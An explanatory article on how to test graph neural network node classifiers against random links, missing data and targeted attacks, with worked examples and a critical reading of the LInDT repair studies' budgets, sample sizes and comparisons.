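# Testing the robustness of graph neural networks under random changes, missing data and targeted attacks

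## How graph neural networks classify nodes and what can go wrong in the graph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as people with friendships, papers with citations or bank accounts with transfers. Its most common use is to sort the items in the network into classes. It classifies each item by combining the item's attributes with those of the items linked to it. The links make GNNs accurate but also fragile, because links are often easy to create. Anyone can follow a stranger on a social network, and the new link changes what the GNN computes for both of them.

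A robustness test measures how much such changes harm a model's predictions. The tester takes a graph on which the model works well, alters some links or attributes, and counts the predictions that become wrong. The alterations can simulate users who link at random without malicious intent, missing records, or an attacker who wants one particular account misclassified. The study in the next section tests a single classifier under all three conditions.

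### Five users and one average

Take a social network with five users: Ann, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eva. The operator wants to know who is mainly a sports fan and who is mainly a music fan. Each user is a node and each friendship a link (many papers say "edge"). The features of a node are two numbers, the share of the user's posts about sport and the share about music:

| User | Sport | Music | Friends |
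|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.4 | 0.6 | Ben, Carla |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.1 | Ann, Carla |
| Carla | 0.8 | 0.2 | Ann, Ben |
| Dan | 0.1 | 0.9 | Eva |
| Eva | 0.2 | 0.8 | Dan |

Ben and Dan have told the operator which group they belong to, so their nodes have labels. Node classification here means predicting the other three labels from the features, the links and the known labels. Usually, the unlabelled nodes are already in the graph while the model trains, which *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) calls the transductive setting. Even a few labels can help a lot in this setting, because the links carry information from labelled nodes to unlabelled ones.

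The standard simple GNN is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer of it computes

$$H_{\text{out}} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\,H_{\text{in}}\,W\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ adds a link from every node to itself, so that a node's own features count too. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ contains the row sums of $\tilde{A}$, which are each node's number of links plus one. The matrix $H_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, with one row per node, and for the first layer it is the feature matrix $X$. Training adjusts the weights $W$, which all nodes share. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity,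 usually one that turns negative numbers into zero.

For a single node $i$, the part before the weights is a sum over the node and its neighbours, in which node $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$ and $\tilde{d}$ is a node's number of links plus one. Ann, Ben and Carla have two friends each, so $\tilde{d} = 3$ for each of them and every weight is 1/3. Ann's new sport value is (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3 = 0.7, and the new music value is (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.3. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the trained weights leave these numbers unchanged and the larger one decides the class. The GCN then correctly classifies Ann as a sports fan, even though Ann posts about concerts. The baseline, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), uses only a node's own features, so it would compare 0.4 with 0.6 and misclassify Ann.

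Suppose Ann now gains two false friendships, with Dan and Eva. Her $\tilde{d}$ rises to 5, while her four friends have 3 each. Ann's own features get weight 1/5 and each friend's get $1/\sqrt{15}$, about 0.258. Sport comes to 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.258 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.60, and music to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.258 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.64. The prediction flips from sport to music, although Ann's posts and the model are unchanged. A false friendship with Dan alone would not have flipped it (0.62 for sport, 0.50 for music). The MLP baseline still gives the same wrong answer for Ann.

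A working GCN usually has two layers:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

Here $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the weights of the first and second layers, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each node's final numbers into class probabilities. Training lowers the prediction error on the labelled nodes only. The second layer brings in information from friends of friends, so a false link between two other people can change the prediction for Ann. The second layer is still worth having because it improves accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that it raised a GCN's accuracy from 71% to 80%, while a second layer in a network that doesn't use the links raised accuracy only from 53% to 56%. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three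 layers.

### Homophily

Averaging helped Ann in the clean graph because her friends shared her interest. The tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily, and its opposite is heterophily. The usual measure is the edge homophily ratio $h$, the fraction of links that join two nodes of the same class. In the five-user network, $h$ is 4/4 = 1 before the false friendships are added and 4/6, about 0.67, afterward. Researchers typically call a graph homophilous when $h$ is between 0.5 and 1, according to *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021).

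Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020) measured how much a GCN depends on this in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, using artificial graphs in which they could set $h$ to any value. At $h = 0.7$ a GCN classified 85% of the test nodes correctly and the MLP baseline 72%. At $h = 0.1$ the GCN fell to 37%, while the MLP stayed at 75%. The GCN did worse because, when most neighbours belong to other classes, averaging blurs a node's own features until nodes of different classes look alike. GraphSAGE, a GNN that keeps a node's own features separate from the neighbours' average, still reached 73% at $h = 0.1$.

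A GCN can still be useful on a graph with low homophily. *Exploiting Neighbor Effect* (2022) points out that Chameleon (links between Wikipedia pages) and Actor both have a homophily ratio of about 0.22, yet GCN accuracy is about 60% on Chameleon and 30% on Actor. The GCN is more accurate than the MLP baseline on Chameleon but less accurate on Actor. Links between classes can carry information if they follow a pattern. For example, if sports fans reliably befriended music fans, having many music fans as friends would be good evidence that someone is a sports fan.

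The ratio has two further weaknesses for a tester. First, it depends on the number of classes and their balance, so *Graph Neural Convection-Diffusion with Heterophily* (2023) uses an adjusted version, from Platonov and colleagues, which subtracts the share of same-class links that chance would produce. For two equally large and equally connected classes, $h = 0.5$ is what chance would produce, and the adjusted value is 0. For seven such classes, the same $h$ gives an adjusted value of about 0.42. Second, $h$ describes the whole graph, while a shallow GNN uses only a node's surroundings. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) therefore uses a local ratio, the share of a node's links that lead to its own class. Ann's local ratio drops from 1 to 0.5. Two false links in a graph of several thousand would barely change $h$, but they could still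 cause the GNN to misclassify the node they touch.

### The graphs in most tests

Most published tests use three citation graphs. Each node is a scientific paper, each link is a citation, the node's features record which words occur in the paper, and its class is the paper's research topic. The sizes and accuracies below come from Kipf and Welling, who trained on 20 labelled papers per class. The homophily ratios come from Zhu and colleagues.

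| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 |
| Links | 5,429 | 4,732 | 44,338 |
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Features per node | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 |
| Labelled nodes in training | 140 | 120 | 60 |
| Homophily ratio | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| GCN accuracy | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| MLP accuracy | 55.1% | 46.5% | 71.4% |

The last two rows show that the links raise accuracy by 26 percentage points on Cora and by fewer than 8 on PubMed, so a defence that ignored the graph would lose a lot of accuracy on Cora but little on PubMed. The graphs are also sparse. Nodes have on average four links on Cora and fewer than three on Citeseer, so two or three changes can outnumber a typical node's real neighbours.

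Link counts differ between versions of these datasets. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) list 3,668 links for Citeseer in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, while the older table lists 4,732. Changing "5% of the links" would mean changing 183 in one version and 237 in the other, so a tester has to report the count.

Bahi notes that researchers now consider the citation graphs too small to tell good models apart. But attacks on larger graphs can take too long to run. Ngo and colleagues could complete only three of their seven attacks within a 120-hour limit on OGB-arXiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes. To test heterophily, they added Chameleon and a similar Wikipedia graph, Squirrel.

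### The choices that define a test

A perturbation is any change to the links or features of the clean graph. How a tester should choose the change depends on who would make it. The tester should use random changes to represent a user who links to strangers without meaning harm (called a perturbator here), and the most damaging changes they can find to represent an attacker. Attackers can find damaging changes by using rules and search or by following the gradient of the model's error. Later sections cover both methods.

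The perturbation can affect links or features. Links get most of the attention. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) examined seven defences, only one of which came from a paper that also discussed changes to features. For a real system, the choice between links and features should depend on what outsiders can alter. A spammer can write the spam account's text and choose whom it follows, but cannot change other users' posts.

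Timing matters as well. In an evasion test the model trains on the clean graph and the changes come afterwards. In a poisoning test the changes come first and the model trains on the damaged graph, so its weights may go wrong along with its input. Write $A'$ for the changed adjacency matrix, $f_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, and $y$ for the true labels. In both cases the attacker looks for

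$$\max_{A'} \; \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y\right)$$

where $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ measures how wrong the predictions are. For evasion, $\theta^*$ comes from training on $A$ and stays fixed. For poisoning, $\theta^*$ comes from training on $A'$, so every candidate change implies a new training run. That makes poisoning harder to compute, and many attackers take a shortcut: they find the changes for the evasion case and then let the model retrain on them. Poisoning fits the transductive setting better, since there the graph that the model classifies is also the graph it trains on. Evasion fits systems that meet new nodes after training.

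A targeted (or local) attack is meant to change the prediction for one chosen node, while a global attack is meant to lower accuracy across the whole test set. Some papers use "targeted" only for attacks that force a particular wrong class, so readers have to check which sense applies.

Without a limit on the changes every test would end in failure, because an attacker could rewrite the graph. The limit is the budget $\Delta$. For links, Mujkanovic and colleagues write it as

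$$\lVert A' - A \rVert_0 \le 2\Delta$$

where the left side counts the entries in which the two matrices differ. The factor 2 is there because each friendship fills two entries: one in Ann's row and Dan's column, another in Dan's row and Ann's column. Ann's two false friendships change four entries and use a budget of $\Delta = 2$. Ngo and colleagues count each pair of nodes once and add the feature changes to the same total:

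$$\sum_{u}\sum_{v} |X_{uv} - X'_{uv}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

For link changes, the two conventions give the same $\Delta$, but a tester who mixes them up will allow twice or half the intended number of changes. A fixed budget also affects nodes very differently, since five changes overwhelm a paper with two citations but barely affect one with fifty. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore set local budgets as a percentage of the node's links, so a 70% budget allows seven changes for a node with ten neighbours. For global attacks, they used a percentage of all links in the graph.

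The remaining choice is how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and all the data. A gray-box attacker, as Ngo and colleagues define it, has the training data and labels but no access to the tested model, and so trains a surrogate model, uses it to compute the changes, and hopes they transfer. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels. Gray-box tests are closer to what most real attackers could manage, but white-box tests reveal more about the model, because an attack can show only that a model is at least this weak. If an attacker with little knowledge fails, a better-informed one might still have succeeded. Mujkanovic and colleagues go furthest and assume an attacker who also knows every detail of the defence, which makes the attack adaptive.

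### Defences that recur in the tests

Most of the defences below try to remove suspicious links or give them less weight, and the others change how the model trains. The descriptions follow Mujkanovic and colleagues, except for that of DropEdge.

- Jaccard-GCN deletes, before training, every link between two nodes whose features overlap too little (for papers, the words they share as a fraction of the words that occur in either).
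- GNNGuard filters links by the similarity of their endpoints too, but does so again in each layer of the network.
- SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the broad pattern of who links to whom and drops much of the fine detail.
- ProGNN learns a cleaner graph together with the classifier, under penalties that favour few links, low rank, similar neighbours and closeness to the original graph.
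- GRAND blanks out random features, spreads the rest over several steps of neighbours, and trains the classifier to give consistent answers across the randomised copies.
- DropEdge deletes a fresh random share of the links in each round of training.
- RGCN uses Gaussian distributions as hidden states in place of fixed numbers, and gives less weight to those with high variance.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the neighbour average with a smooth version of the median, which a few extreme neighbours cannot pull far.

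The two similarity filters assume homophily and go wrong where it is absent. On Chameleon, Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard pruned all the links in the graph. The model then no longer used the graph, so changing links had no effect, and every attack scored a misclassification rate of exactly zero at every budget. This result would be misleading if read as a perfect defence, because it came from discarding the graph.

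## One classifier tested in all three scenarios

In *Robust Node Classification on Graphs*, Zhuang and Al Hasan (2022) exposed one GCN to random links, missing data and deliberate attacks, then tried to repair its predictions each time with a method they call LInDT. The study is a convenient template for testers because the model and data splits stay the same throughout. However, several of its choices make the three results hard to compare.

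### The set-up

The GCN has two layers and 200 hidden units. It classifies the nodes of five graphs: Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, Coauthor and AMZcobuy. Coauthor contains 18,333 computer scientists in 15 classes and links those who have published together. AMZcobuy contains 7,650 photography products in 8 classes and links those that Amazon customers buy together. All five graphs are homophilous, with ratios between 0.74 and 0.83.

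Zhuang and Al Hasan used 10% of the nodes for training, 20% for validation and 70% for testing, which gives 1,896 test nodes on Cora. They gave a tenth of the training nodes a random wrong label, because some label noise can make a classifier more robust. They left the training graph otherwise clean and changed only the validation and test graphs, after training, so these are evasion tests.

- In the random scenario, perturbators make up 1% of the validation or test nodes. Each links at random to up to 100 other nodes.
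- In the sparsity scenario, the chosen nodes lose 90% of their links and all of their features.
- In the attack scenario, an attacker changes the links and features of chosen nodes with a strength of 2, which means 2 link changes and 20 feature changes per node. On the two denser graphs, Zhuang and Al Hasan first thinned out the links and then chose targets with fewer than ten.

The attack is "direct", meaning that the attacker alters the target node itself and not its neighbours. It is also "non-targeted", meaning that any wrong class counts as a success, although the attacker still aims at chosen nodes.

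### Two earlier versions of the test

The random scenario comes from Zhuang and Al Hasan (2022), *Deperturbation of Online Social Networks via Bayesian Label Transition*, which introduced a repair method called GraphLT. Zhuang and Al Hasan had in mind business accounts that befriend strangers to promote a product. These accounts obey the network's rules, so the operator has no grounds to delete them, and it makes sense to correct the classifier's output instead. On Cora, the random links cut a GCN's accuracy from 83.03% to 27.80%, and GraphLT raised it only to 27.81%. On Coauthor, the links cut accuracy from 92.29% to 35.75%, and GraphLT raised it to 48.62%.

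GraphLT also has an advantage that few real systems would have: it receives a label for every test node, and 90% of these labels are correct. On clean Cora, accuracy after the repair was 98% when all the supplied labels were correct, 94% when 10% were wrong and 78% when 30% were wrong, so the repair was largely reproducing the supplied labels. Under random links on Cora, its accuracy was below the 90% it would have scored by returning those labels unchanged.

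The attack scenario comes from Zhuang and Al Hasan's *Defending Graph Convolutional Networks against Dynamic Graph Perturbations via Bayesian Self-supervision* (2022). Their method, GraphSS, replaces the supplied test labels with the GCN's own predictions, which is much more realistic. They used a 2018 attack by Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, at strength 2 on the citation graphs and 5 on the denser ones. The GCN fell from 81.46% to 17.01% on Cora, and GraphSS raised it to 65.38%. On Coauthor the three figures were 92.01%, 42.85% and 89.51%.

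LInDT builds on GraphSS and adds the sparsity scenario. In the doctoral dissertation *Improving the Robustness of Artificial Neural Networks via Bayesian Approaches*, Zhuang (2023) presents the three methods as one series and repeats the LInDT protocol unchanged.

### How the repair works

LInDT leaves the damaged links in place and works on the predicted labels.

1. The GCN trains on the clean training graph, with its 10% of wrong labels.
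2. For each test node, the GCN computes class probabilities and a predicted label. LInDT stores this label.
3. LInDT builds a label transition matrix, which has one row and one column per class. The entry in row $k$ and column $k'$ estimates how often a node that really belongs to class $k$ carries the label $k'$. The first version of the matrix comes from the training graph, where LInDT can compare the GCN's predictions with the given labels.
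4. LInDT draws a new label for every test node from the GCN's probabilities and the matrix, and replaces the draw with a neighbour's label if it looks uncertain.
5. It updates the matrix from the new labels, periodically retrains the GCN on them, and returns to step 4. Cora takes 100 such rounds and Coauthor 90. The matrix from the training graph stays in use for about the first 40.

GraphSS draws the labels by Gibbs sampling, a technique that redraws one unknown at a time while holding all the others fixed. For node $n$ with stored label $y_n$, the probability of class $k$ is

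$$P(z_n = k \mid \text{all other labels}) \;\propto\; \bar{P}(k \mid v_n)\;\frac{\alpha_{y_n} + C_{k y_n}}{\sum_{k'} \left(\alpha_{k'} + C_{k k'}\right)}$$

The first factor is the GCN's probability for class $k$. The second uses $C_{kk'}$, the number of other nodes that currently have the inferred label $k$ and the stored label $k'$. The constants $\alpha$, which GraphSS sets to 1, keep the fraction from becoming extreme when the counts are small.

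Suppose Ann's network from the last section had a few hundred users, and false friendships had pushed many sports fans towards music. The GCN gives Ann a probability of 0.45 for sport and 0.55 for music, so her stored label is music. Among the other users, 78 of the 98 now inferred to be sports fans have the stored label music, as do 58 of the 98 inferred to be music fans. Sport then gets 0.45 × 79/100 ≈ 0.356 and music 0.55 × 59/100 ≈ 0.325. After rescaling, the chance of drawing sport is 52%, so the correction slightly favours sport where the GCN favoured music. This happens because "music" has become a common label for sports fans across the whole graph. The second factor doesn't depend on who Ann's friends are.

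The repair in GraphSS depends on updating the matrix. When Zhuang and Al Hasan froze the matrix, the repair did not change accuracy. Retraining the GCN helped further, but only with an updated matrix.

LInDT makes two changes to this procedure. First, after every round, it multiplies each $\alpha_k$ by the number of nodes now inferred to be in class $k$ divided by the number in the previous round, so that growing classes become more likely. Second, it replaces uncertain labels using the labels of directly linked nodes. It treats a newly drawn label as uncertain if it differs from the node's label in the previous round or from its stored label. The three versions of this rule pick a neighbour's label at random, take the majority label, or weight each neighbour's vote by that neighbour's number of links.

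Borrowing depends on homophily and on having more real neighbours than false ones. If Ann has one false friend, the majority for sport is two to one, and if she has two, the vote is tied. Weighting by links adds another risk when perturbators are present, because a single neighbour with 100 links outweighs a dozen ordinary ones.

### Accuracy before and after the repair

The table gives Zhuang and Al Hasan's accuracy figures for Cora and Coauthor, in percent. The third column shows the GraphSS repair, the fourth adds the rescaled $\alpha$, and the last adds neighbour labels by majority.

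| Graph and scenario | Before repair | GraphSS | Rescaled α | Neighbour labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random | 48.95 | 82.61 | 83.68 | 84.21 |
| Cora, sparsity | 71.73 | 79.32 | 79.48 | 79.48 |
| Cora, attack | 33.86 | 38.10 | 39.68 | 78.84 |
| Coauthor, random | 38.63 | 88.42 | 89.66 | 90.59 |
| Coauthor, sparsity | 86.62 | 90.15 | 91.06 | 91.22 |
| Coauthor, attack | 58.69 | 74.52 | 76.39 | 80.31 |

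The final scores on Cora are fairly similar, between 78% and 85%, but the part of the method that contributed most varied by scenario. With random links, the transition matrix produced nearly all of the improvement, and neighbour labels added half a point. Under attack, the matrix recovered only 6 points and neighbour labels another 39. This makes sense if the attack leaves most of a target's neighbours alone, because their predictions are still right and, on a graph with a homophily ratio of 0.81, they usually share the target's class. Testing only the random scenario would have made neighbour labels seem barely useful.

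Under sparsity, neighbour labels added nothing on Cora or Citeseer, to two decimal places, and at most 0.2 points on the other graphs. Zhuang and Al Hasan attribute this to the missing links and features. If each link disappears with 90% probability, a Cora paper with four links has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of losing them all, which leaves it with no neighbour labels to use.

Repair can also reduce accuracy. On Citeseer, the GCN's accuracy with random links was 45.92%. GraphSS lowered it to 31.33%, while the three versions of LInDT raised it to between 65% and 71%. Even on the clean graph, the GCN never predicted one of Citeseer's six classes, and Zhuang and Al Hasan acknowledge that LInDT cannot restore such a class.

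### Unequal budgets

On Coauthor, random links by harmless users left the GCN 20 points lower than a deliberate attack did. The budgets behind the "before repair" results are very different, so that column does not rank the dangers.

If 1% of Cora's 1,896 test nodes are perturbators, there are 19 of them. Each can add up to 100 links, for a total of up to 1,900, or 35% of the 5,429 links in the clean graph. An attack on 19 nodes at strength 2 would change 38 links, one fiftieth of that maximum, along with 380 feature entries. A paper with four citations could gain 100 false ones in the random scenario, but would gain or lose only two in the attack.

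The random links also reach far more of the graph. If the perturbators choose their contacts evenly among the test nodes, about 64% of the other test nodes gain at least one false neighbour. Zhuang and Al Hasan report that accuracy over all Cora test nodes fell from 79.64% to 46.57% in this scenario, so the harm spread well beyond the perturbators.

Under random links, the GCN did best on AMZcobuy (81.25%), whose test nodes have 33 links on average. The attack scenario evens out differences in link count between datasets by targeting only nodes with few links.

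The severity of a scenario depends on its budget relative to the nodes it affects. The names "random" and "adversarial" indicate who might make the changes, but little about how much damage to expect. To compare the two, a tester should apply the same number of changes to the same nodes in both, for example two random link changes and two chosen by the attacker, and then increase both numbers together.

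### How many nodes were scored

Nineteen nodes are too few for a precise accuracy figure. If $p$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ the number of scored nodes, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4895 \times 0.5105}{19}} \approx 0.115$$

or 11.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 22 points each way, so a reported 48.95% would be compatible with anything from 26% to 71%. A single node would be worth 5.3 points. This calculation treats the nodes as independent, which nodes in one graph are not, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

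The published scores do not fit 19 nodes, however. With 19 nodes, one run can produce 47.37% (9 correct) or 52.63% (10 correct) but nothing in between. A score of 48.95% is 93 out of 190. Ten runs with 19 nodes each could also produce that score, but not the attack scores on Cora, which all fit fractions of 189 (64/189 is 33.86%). The Citeseer score of 45.92% is 107 out of 233. These denominators are a tenth of the test nodes, so Zhuang and Al Hasan probably scored 10% of them rather than the 1% they give for the perturbators.

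With 190 nodes, the standard error falls to 3.6 points and the 95% interval to about 7 points each way. The large gains from the repair are then well outside the sampling error, but the differences between the three neighbour rules are not. On Cora under random links, the rules scored 84.74%, 84.21% and 83.63%, each about one node apart.

The larger count makes the budget unclear. Zhuang and Al Hasan seem to call the perturbators "victim nodes", and they report accuracy on victim nodes. If all 190 scored nodes were perturbators with 100 links each, the random scenario added as many as 19,000 links to Cora, three and a half times the number in the clean graph.

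The sparsity scores appear to have yet another denominator. On Cora, 71.73% is 1,360 out of 1,896, the entire test set. Most of those nodes must have kept their features, because a GCN could not classify 72% of them correctly into seven classes if none had any. The drop from the clean accuracy of 79.64% amounts to 150 nodes. If a tenth of the test nodes lost their features, the GCN would have classified about 151 of them correctly beforehand, so the figures are consistent with it failing on practically every node that lost its features. In that case, sparsity looks like the mildest scenario on Cora mainly because nine tenths of the scored nodes kept their features.

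A tester can prevent such puzzles by reporting, for each scenario, how many nodes were changed, how many were scored, and how many were both.

### Rival defences

Zhuang and Al Hasan compared LInDT with eight other methods, but only under random links. LInDT came first on all five graphs. Its average over the three neighbour rules was 84.19% on Cora and 90.60% on Coauthor.

MC Dropout came closest to LInDT on Cora, at 80.53%. It switches off random hidden units of the GCN during prediction as well as training, which also makes it possible to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. It scored 3.7 points below LInDT, a difference of 7 nodes out of 190, which is smaller than the standard error of about 3.9 points. Both methods used the same GCN architecture, and this simple change raised the undefended model's score from 48.95% to 80.53%, about 90% of LInDT's gain. MC Dropout also took 2.4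 seconds to run on Cora, against 29 for LInDT. On Coauthor it scored 88.40% and took 6 seconds, against 184 for LInDT.

Nobody can tell from this comparison how the rivals would have done under sparsity or attack. The GraphSS paper by Zhuang and Al Hasan does compare several of them under attack, and the order is quite different. Accuracy on Cora, in percent:

| Defence | Random links (LInDT paper) | Attack (GraphSS paper) |
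|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | 66.32 | 62.31 |
| RGCN | 62.63 | 31.72 |
| ProGNN | 52.63 | 58.72 |
| GRAND | 52.34 | 34.78 |
| SVD-GCN | 50.53 | 54.65 |

RGCN beat ProGNN by 10 points under random links and trailed it by 27 under attack. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the GCN in the GraphSS paper trained on 40% of the nodes rather than 10%. The split matters, since GraphSS scored 65.38% under attack on Cora in one paper and 38.10% in the other. Even so, a reversal this large is a good reason not to assume that a defence's rank in one scenario will hold in another.

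### Retraining and poisoning

The repair retrains the GCN on the test graph every ten rounds, so the final predictions come from a different model than the one attacked. In the attack scenario, the attacker computes the changes against the original GCN, which stays fixed, and cannot make further changes after LInDT responds. An attacker who expected the retraining might choose different links, and the 78.84% on Cora does not cover that case.

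Zhuang and Al Hasan do not specify whether the GCN makes the predictions that LInDT stores in step 2 before or after the test graph is damaged. If it makes them before, the repair has access to almost everything the damage destroyed and only needs to restore it. This would fit the sparsity result on Cora, where accuracy after the repair (79.48%) is nearly the same as on the clean graph (79.64%). An operator of a social network may well have last week's predictions on file, so using them would be a legitimate defence for existing users, but it would not be available for new ones.

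None of the three methods covers poisoning. LInDT needs a clean training graph for both its GCN and its transition matrix, and Zhuang and Al Hasan state that it cannot handle attacks on that graph. This is a considerable restriction for citation graphs like Cora, where a model usually trains on the same graph it later classifies.

### Later tests with several scenarios

*Enhancing the Resilience of Graph Neural Networks to Topological Perturbations* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presents TraTopo, a method intended to fix LInDT's weakness under sparsity. TraTopo finds uncertain nodes with fewer than three links and predicts which links they might be missing. It scores nearby nodes by how often a random walk from the uncertain node visits them and by how central they are, then links the uncertain node to the ten best before borrowing a label.

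They repeated the three scenarios on Cora, Citeseer and AMZcobuy. Under sparsity on Cora, the GCN scored 70.09%, LInDT 79.54% and TraTopo 79.64%. TraTopo's improvement over LInDT is 2 nodes out of 1,896, and it showed no improvement on Citeseer. This is probably because TraTopo finds candidates by following existing links, so a node that has lost all its links still has no candidates. Under attack on Cora, the score rose from 77.22% to 77.78%, which fits a gain of 1 node out of 180.

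Under random links on Citeseer, TraTopo reached 52.79%, below LInDT's 60.52%. Scoring candidates by random walk alone gave 63.52%, so how candidates were scored mattered more than whether links were added.

TraTopo's comparison with other defences again covers only random links, and the other defences' scores are within about a tenth of a point of those in the LInDT paper. The comparison lists TraTopo's score on Cora as 79.64%, which matches its result under sparsity, but its result under random links was 78.95%. This is a small mix-up between the two scenarios.

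The most useful results of the repetition are those for the undefended GCN. With the same data split and the same amount of label noise, He and colleagues measured 61.11% on Cora under attack, where Zhuang and Al Hasan had measured 33.86%. On Citeseer they measured 29.73% instead of 4.31%. Sampling error on about 190 nodes cannot explain the 27-point gap on Cora. The choice of targets or some detail of the attack must have differed, so a tester should repeat each scenario with several random sets of targets and publish the spread. The GraphSS paper did something similar with five random subgraphs per dataset.

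Chiu's (2022) master's thesis, *Learning Robust Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks and Label Scarcity*, covers attacks, wrong labels and heterophily, each of which may coincide with a shortage of labels. Its method, HRGNN, creates artificial nodes with known labels and links them to the real ones, so that the GNN's ordinary averaging mixes reliable information into each node. The LInDT protocol leaves out wrong labels and heterophily. Its five graphs are all homophilous, and on a heterophilous graph, copying a neighbour's label as LInDT does could replace correct predictions with wrong ones. Chiu also pairs conditions, whereas Zhuang and Al Hasan applied each kind of damage on its own. Pairing them is closer to practice, since a new social network with few labelled users may well attract spammers at the same time.

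## Random changes by users who mean no harm

Zhuang and Al Hasan's perturbators imitate businesses that befriend strangers to promote a product. Graphs can have wrong or missing links for many other reasons. Goel and Kanniainen (2026), in *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, give some examples: a citation can connect papers from different fields, two papers on the same topic may never cite each other, and a link in a social network may reflect only incidental contact. In a random test, the tester produces such errors by chance, without using knowledge of the model.

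### Setting up the test

1. Choose the real process to imitate. Careless users mostly add links. Recording errors lose links or attach them to the wrong node. Spam-like promotion adds many links to a few accounts.
2. Choose additions, deletions or rewiring, and a budget, usually a percentage of the links in the clean graph. On Cora, 10% is 543 links.
3. Spread the changes over the whole graph or concentrate them on a few nodes.
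4. Make the changes before training or after it.
5. Repeat everything with new random draws, and report the spread of the results as well as the average.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022) give exact rules for adding, deleting and rewiring links. To add a link, they draw two nodes at random and link them unless they are already linked. To delete one, they draw an existing link and remove it only if both of its nodes have at least one other link. To rewire, they delete a link and connect one of its nodes to a different node. The restriction on deletions makes the test milder. The average F1 score (a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1) was 0.651 when deletions could not split the graph into separate pieces and 0.612 when they could.

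Drawing new partners from the whole graph suits promoters better than ordinary users, who often meet through friends. Fox and Rajamanickam (2019), in *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?*, therefore also tested a local version, in which new links could only join nodes two or three steps apart. On a homophilic graph, local links should do less harm, because a friend of a friend often belongs to the same class. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *EvenNet*, give the probability of this as $h^2 + (1-h)^2/(C-1)$ for $C$ equally large classes that mix evenly, where $h$ is the homophily ratio. For Cora, with a ratio of 0.81 and seven classes, that is 66%, compared with 14% for a partner drawn from the whole graph. Drawing partners uniformly would overstate the damage from careless links made through friends.

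A test should change the graph at the same stage as users would in the real system. *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* (2026) describes an evasion test, which changes the graph after training, that randomly adds or removes 10%, 30% or 50% of the links. If the operator retrains the model on the changed graph, a poisoning test, which changes the graph before training, is a better match. Training on a noisy graph lets the model adjust to the noise, but too much noise can also make the training fail.

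A tester needs to repeat a random test because the choice of a few links can decide the result. When Ngo and colleagues flipped random links of chosen nodes on Cora, as a baseline for their attacks, one GNN's misclassification rate had a standard deviation of 10 to 13 percentage points across repetitions. A tester who compares several models should also give them all the same damaged graphs. *G-NAC* (2026), a study of clustering, did this with ten matched draws per condition, so no method got an easier set of changes.

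### How random links dilute a neighbourhood

Take a node with four neighbours of its own class in a graph with seven classes. A GNN that averages the node and its neighbours starts with a same-class share of 100%. Now add $r$ links to random nodes. On average, one in seven of the new neighbours belongs to the node's class, so the share becomes

$$s(r) = \frac{5 + r/7}{5 + r}$$

| Random links added | Share of own class | Share of each other class |
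|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 86% | 2% |
| 4 | 62% | 6% |
| 10 | 43% | 10% |
| 100 | 18% | 14% |

A node with four random links added has as many false neighbours as real ones, but the false ones are split among seven classes, so the node's own class still leads by a factor of ten. This is why a little random noise usually does little harm on a homophilic graph. With a hundred random links, the node's own class leads by only about five neighbours. The number of neighbours from any one class varies by three or four by chance, so some other class is at least as common about half the time.

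Suppose a tester adds 1,000 links to Cora. If the links are spread evenly over its 2,708 nodes, each node gains 0.74 false neighbours on average, and the share of a typical node's neighbours that belong to its own class falls to about 89%. If ten perturbators add 100 links each, their shares fall to 18%, while most of their contacts gain one false neighbour and still have a share of 86%. The ten perturbators make up only 0.4% of the graph, so misclassifying all of them would barely change the overall accuracy. The tester should therefore score perturbators, their contacts and all other nodes separately.

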